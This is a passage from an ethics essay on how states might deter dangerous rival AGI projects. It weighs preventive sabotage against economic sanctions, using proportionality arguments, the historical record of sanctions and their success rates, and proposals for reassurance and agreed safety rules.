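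These arguments help Hendrycks and Khoja in principle, because they allow defence against a danger that is still some way off. But no government has evidence about superintelligence as good as the diary. McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just but very rarely is, and he warns that governments tend to believe they are in the right whenever they make or face a threat. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* gives a reason to share that worry. It finds that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, but that states are relatively more likely to attack preventively to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that attacked to keep its own monopoly could hardly justify the attack as defence against someone else's.

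The legal case for self-defence is weaker still. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* argues that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. It adds that carefully limited cyber sabotage might be lawful anyway, because it would not be a use of force. The moral case may be similar, since corrupting a training run at a remote site requires much less evidence to justify than a missile strike.

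Proportionality also depends on how much danger the sabotage would remove. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but invented ones can illustrate the point. Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, and sabotage reduces this only to 0.9 per cent because the rival will probably rebuild. That saves eight million lives on average. If the sabotage also brings a 5 per cent chance of a war that kills 100 million people, it causes five million deaths on average and still looks worthwhile. At a 10 per cent chance of war, it causes ten million and no longer looks worthwhile. If the project's original risk was only 0.01 per cent and sabotage removed a tenth of it, even a 0.1 per cent chance of the same war would outweigh the benefit.

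### Small losses for a billion people

An economic threat may cost each person very little. Suppose either sanctions costing each of a billion people $100 or a missile strike killing 50 technicians would stop a dangerous project. The sanctions would cost $100 billion in total. If we value preventing a death at $10 million and simply add up the harms, that loss is as bad as 10,000 deaths, so the strike is much the better choice.

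Most people find this hard to accept. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. But Alastair Norcross, who defends adding up harms, points out that people accept road deaths for small conveniences. A lower speed limit would save lives, yet few countries set it as low as they could.

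Limited aggregation is a compromise between these views, and Alex Voorhoeve has given one of the best-known versions. It allows many smaller harms to outweigh a larger one only if each smaller harm is serious enough compared with the larger one. Perhaps a thousand people going blind could outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could. On this view, a loss of $100 is normally too small to count against a death, so the sanctions are better than the strike.

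Limited aggregation therefore makes a small, widely shared loss easy to justify if it prevents deaths. Simple addition is less favourable to deterrence, because enough lost prosperity could outweigh the lives deterrence saves. But limited aggregation also gives a government a reason to find out who bears the loss. An average loss of $100 might be trivial to an executive in Beijing but equal a term's school fees for a family in Gansu. If a child has to leave school at 12 as a result, that harm is serious enough to be weighed against other serious harms.

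Lost income can also raise death rates slightly. If the sanctions increased each person's risk of dying by one in a million, about 1,000 people in a population of a billion would die, twenty times as many as the strike would kill. Some defenders of limited aggregation look at each person's risk beforehand and would ignore one in a million as trivial, while others count the 1,000 deaths that would actually result. Counting the deaths seems more reasonable here, because a government that imposes such sanctions can be almost certain that it will kill people, even if it can't say which ones.

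### Losses that nobody can repay

Money is easier to give back than a life, which makes some economic harm less serious and mistakes easier to correct. If a government sanctions a rival over a training run that turns out to be harmless, it can lift the sanctions and pay damages, whereas it could not undo killing the engineers.

Drew Christiansen and Gerard Powers partly use this difference to set their limit on sanctions. According to the encyclopedia, they would protect civilians from "grave and irreversible harm" but allow lesser, temporary hardships, provided people still have food, medicine and shelter. Their limit would probably allow a two-year pay freeze in a rich country, but it would rule out a shortage of baby formula.

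Many losses that look temporary are permanent for the people who suffer them. A child who is badly malnourished at two can't make up for it by eating well at ten. The Nation's *Chokehold on the World*, an article written after a decade of sanctions on Iraq, describes a generation's loss in nutrition, education and agriculture, and an exodus of the professional class. A government can lift sanctions in a day, but that doesn't bring back the professionals who left. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a lead of a few months could become insurmountable, a country might never recover its technological standing either.

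Sanctions may make even simple repairs impossible. In 1991 American and British bombing broke the windows of a building in Baghdad that housed a UN agency. New glass cost $56,000, and without it the agency could not run air conditioning to protect $4 million worth of computers from the summer heat. The UN asked its own sanctions committee for permission to replace the windows. The United States refused because the work would mean paying Iraqi glaziers, and settling the matter took diplomacy.

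In 2022, more than 30 years after invading Kuwait, Iraq finished paying $52.4 billion in compensation to victims of the invasion. But Iraq had lost a war, and the Security Council took the money from its oil revenue. Nobody could make the United States or China pay in the same way, and both can veto Security Council resolutions.

A promise to pay would also weaken the deterrent. Leverage would lose its force, and even a disabling threat might no longer discourage anyone from starting a project. In the simple model of racing, with a prize *V*, a cost *C* and a chance *s* of sabotage, a refund of *C* makes racing worth on average

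$$(1-s)V - C + sC = (1-s)(V-C)$$

With the refund, a state gains on average from racing whenever the prize is worth more than the project costs and sabotage is not certain to work. With the same $1,000 billion prize and $50 billion cost as before, and a 96 per cent chance of sabotage, a state that races loses $10 billion on average without the refund but gains $38 billion with it.

A saboteur could avoid this problem by compensating only bystanders. If an attack on a data centre destroyed a hospital's records, the attacker could pay the hospital but not the AI project. Promising to do this would make the threat considerably fairer, but keeping the promise would mean admitting to the attack, and covert sabotage depends on the attacker staying unidentified.

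### Woodrow Wilson's "silent, deadly remedy"

People have often recommended economic pressure as a humane substitute for war. After the First World War, the founders of the League of Nations hoped that boycotts would stop aggressors without bloodshed. President Woodrow Wilson called the boycott a "peaceful, silent, deadly remedy", although an Allied naval blockade had just helped cause severe hunger in Germany and Austria. The League later imposed sanctions on Mussolini's Italy, but they failed to stop his aggression.

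The UN Charter kept economic measures as an alternative to force, but the Cold War made them hard to use. The Security Council imposed sanctions on only two countries, Rhodesia and South Africa, in more than four decades. The United States and other governments imposed their own sanctions more often, but a country under American sanctions could usually get support from the Soviet Union, as Cuba did. In the 1990s the Council imposed sanctions on eleven countries, and with the Soviet Union gone, Iraq had no one to support it.

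According to The Nation, hardly anyone asked whether sanctions were ethical before 1990, although governments had imposed them about 120 times since the First World War. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, many people saw sanctions as a middle way between protest and war. The article claims that the sanctions killed more civilians than any weapon of mass destruction ever had. That claim reflects the child-mortality estimates of the time, which later surveys contradict. Still, the sanctions left Iraq destitute, though people had expected them to do very little harm.

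Rodríguez and colleagues report that the average share of countries under sanctions from the United States, the European Union or the UN rose from 8 per cent in the 1960s to 25 per cent in 2010–22. These figures include arms embargoes and other narrow measures, so a country can be counted without facing broad economic sanctions. Most of the growth came from sanctions meant to end wars, protect human rights or promote democracy.

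No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but governments have imposed sanctions hundreds of times since then. This history supports the argument that governments carry out milder threats more often. Making a threat less terrible removes one of the main reasons for not carrying it out. A leader who orders a nuclear strike risks the destruction of his own country, while one who imposes sanctions may lose a few export contracts and may also believe he has chosen the merciful option.

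### A rare disaster and a frequent harm

How much the frequency matters depends on the numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a nuclear threat has a 0.01 per cent chance of being carried out in any year and would kill 100 million people. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 a year. An economic threat that would cost 75,000 lives each time has the same expected toll when its yearly chance is

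$$\frac{10{,}000}{75{,}000} \approx 13.3\%$$

The economic threat has the higher expected toll when the annual rate is above about 13 per cent, or roughly once every seven or eight years. The table compares the two threats at that rate.

| | Nuclear threat | Economic threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 0.01% | 13.3% |
| Deaths each time | 100 million | 75,000 |
| Expected deaths over 30 years | 300,000 | 300,000 |
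| Chance that it never happens in 30 years | 99.7% | 1.4% |

Someone born under the nuclear threat would very probably reach 30 without it killing anyone, while someone born under the economic threat would probably live through about four rounds of sanctions by that age. Yet many people would choose the economic threat, because a country can survive the loss of 75,000 people but perhaps not the sudden loss of 100 million. An estimate of expected deaths doesn't capture this difference unless it includes everyone who would die in the aftermath.

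Death tolls also leave out harms short of death. Including those harms would make the economic threat look worse, since each round of sanctions would make millions of people poorer. Death tolls also don't distinguish between killing people on purpose and killing them as a side effect, or include the lives that either threat might save by preventing a war or a dangerous AI project.

The result also depends heavily on the annual chance of nuclear war, which nobody can measure. If that chance were 0.1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent, expected deaths from the nuclear threat would be 100,000 a year, more than the economic threat would cause even if a government carried it out every year. The argument from frequency therefore doesn't show that economic deterrence is deadlier than nuclear deterrence.

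AI deterrence would operate alongside nuclear deterrence, so any harm it caused would add to the harm from nuclear deterrence. If disputes over sabotage raised the yearly chance of nuclear war from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent, AI deterrence would cause another 10,000 expected deaths a year, even if no one imposed sanctions.

### How often sanctions succeed

An economic threat also has to have a reasonable chance of working. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most comprehensive study of sanctions is by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, whose 2007 edition reports success in about a third of cases. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning government wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the scores multiplied to 9 or more. Two scores of 3 are enough, but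 full compliance doesn't count if sanctions contributed only a little, because 4 times 2 is 8.

In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes, out of 115 cases, listed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He attributed 18 to military force and found no real concession in eight. Six were trade disputes, which he doesn't regard as sanctions, and he thought three were impossible to judge. His success rate was about 4 per cent, compared with 35 per cent in that edition.

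Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions can achieve major political goals without force. Elliott replied that governments seldom use sanctions alone, so sanctions should get some credit when they help. Suppose a government gives in after two years of sanctions and a week of bombing. Pape would credit the bombing, while Elliott might say that the sanctions had weakened the government beforehand. Pape's figure is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to use sanctions in place of war.

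The difference matters for proportionality because, if sanctions succeed 35 per cent of the time, the good done by a success has to be nearly three times as great as the harm of imposing them to break even on average. If they succeed 4 per cent of the time, it has to be about 23 times as great. An AI race may be harder to stop than the average case, because a government that expects superintelligence to bring it dominance would tolerate heavy losses. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions worked about half the time when the demand was modest, but less than a third of the time when it was a major change of policy.

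These studies mostly cover sanctions that governments imposed. In 2003 Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, argued that this misses many successes, because a target that expects to give in has good reason to do so before the sanctions begin. He studied American economic threats and found that many won concessions before any sanctions were imposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government threatens 100 targets. Fifty give in at once, and the government sanctions the other fifty, of which ten give in. The imposed sanctions succeed in 20 per cent of cases, but economic pressure succeeds in 60 per cent overall.

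A newer database by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi covers more than 1,400 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions from 1945 to 2005. There is still no agreed success rate for these cases, partly because many disputes end in a compromise. Whether economic pressure looks like a fairly good tool or a poor one depends a lot on whether a compromise counts as a success.

Necessity requires that no less harmful measure would work. If Hufbauer and colleagues are right, sanctions sometimes meet this requirement, but a government imposing them has to explain why it expects its own case to be among the successful third. If Pape is right, that explanation will rarely be convincing, because hardship that doesn't change the target government's policy can't have been necessary for changing it.

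Drezner's finding strengthens the case for threatening sanctions but weakens the case for imposing them, because the targets most likely to give in have already done so by the time sanctions are imposed. A government may impose them anyway so that other countries will believe its next threat. But it then makes people in the defiant country poorer to influence governments elsewhere, and those people could object to being used this way.

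### Reassurance, resilience and agreed rules

A government may also impose sanctions mainly to express disapproval. The encyclopedia notes that expressing disapproval does not in itself require economic harm, though a costly measure may express it more strongly. If Washington wants to show that it takes a dangerous training run seriously, it could ban exports that its own companies would like to sell, which would cost Americans money without necessarily raising the price of food in China.

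In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the leading country could reduce its rivals' fear by credibly committing never to use AI to threaten their survival. It could promise this publicly or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AI models. Patell and Guest note that Hendrycks and Khoja, who say states can't trust one another with superintelligence, don't consider whether a state could deliberately build that trust.

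They acknowledge that a government that seems to have strong reasons to keep a promise today may have few once it can rule the world, and that the officials who made the promise may have left by then. If everyone knew that one country was about to gain overwhelming power, promises would probably not be enough. But if its rivals are unsure whether such power is possible, or whether the country would abuse it, even partial reassurance might prevent an attack.

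Other proposals concentrate on surviving an AI race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter whatever weapons an adversary's AI produces. Mazarr would combine better defences with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI progress. These measures threaten nobody's economy, but they do little about a system that its own makers can't control, because better defences in one country would not stop another from building one.

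A threat to stop such a system would be easier to justify if it enforced rules both countries had accepted. A chapter on AI competition in the Perry World House collection proposes agreed safety standards, with penalties that escalate from limits on access to advanced chips to embargoes and the threat of military action. It distinguishes penalties for breaking a known standard from a pre-emptive strike, which is more likely when no standard exists. Agreed rules would also answer much of the complaint that such threats are unilateral.

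The proposal includes tariffs on goods unrelated to AI, on the grounds that broader pressure might work better on some countries. Under the necessity test, a government should not use these tariffs until it has good reason to think that cutting off the chips would fail.
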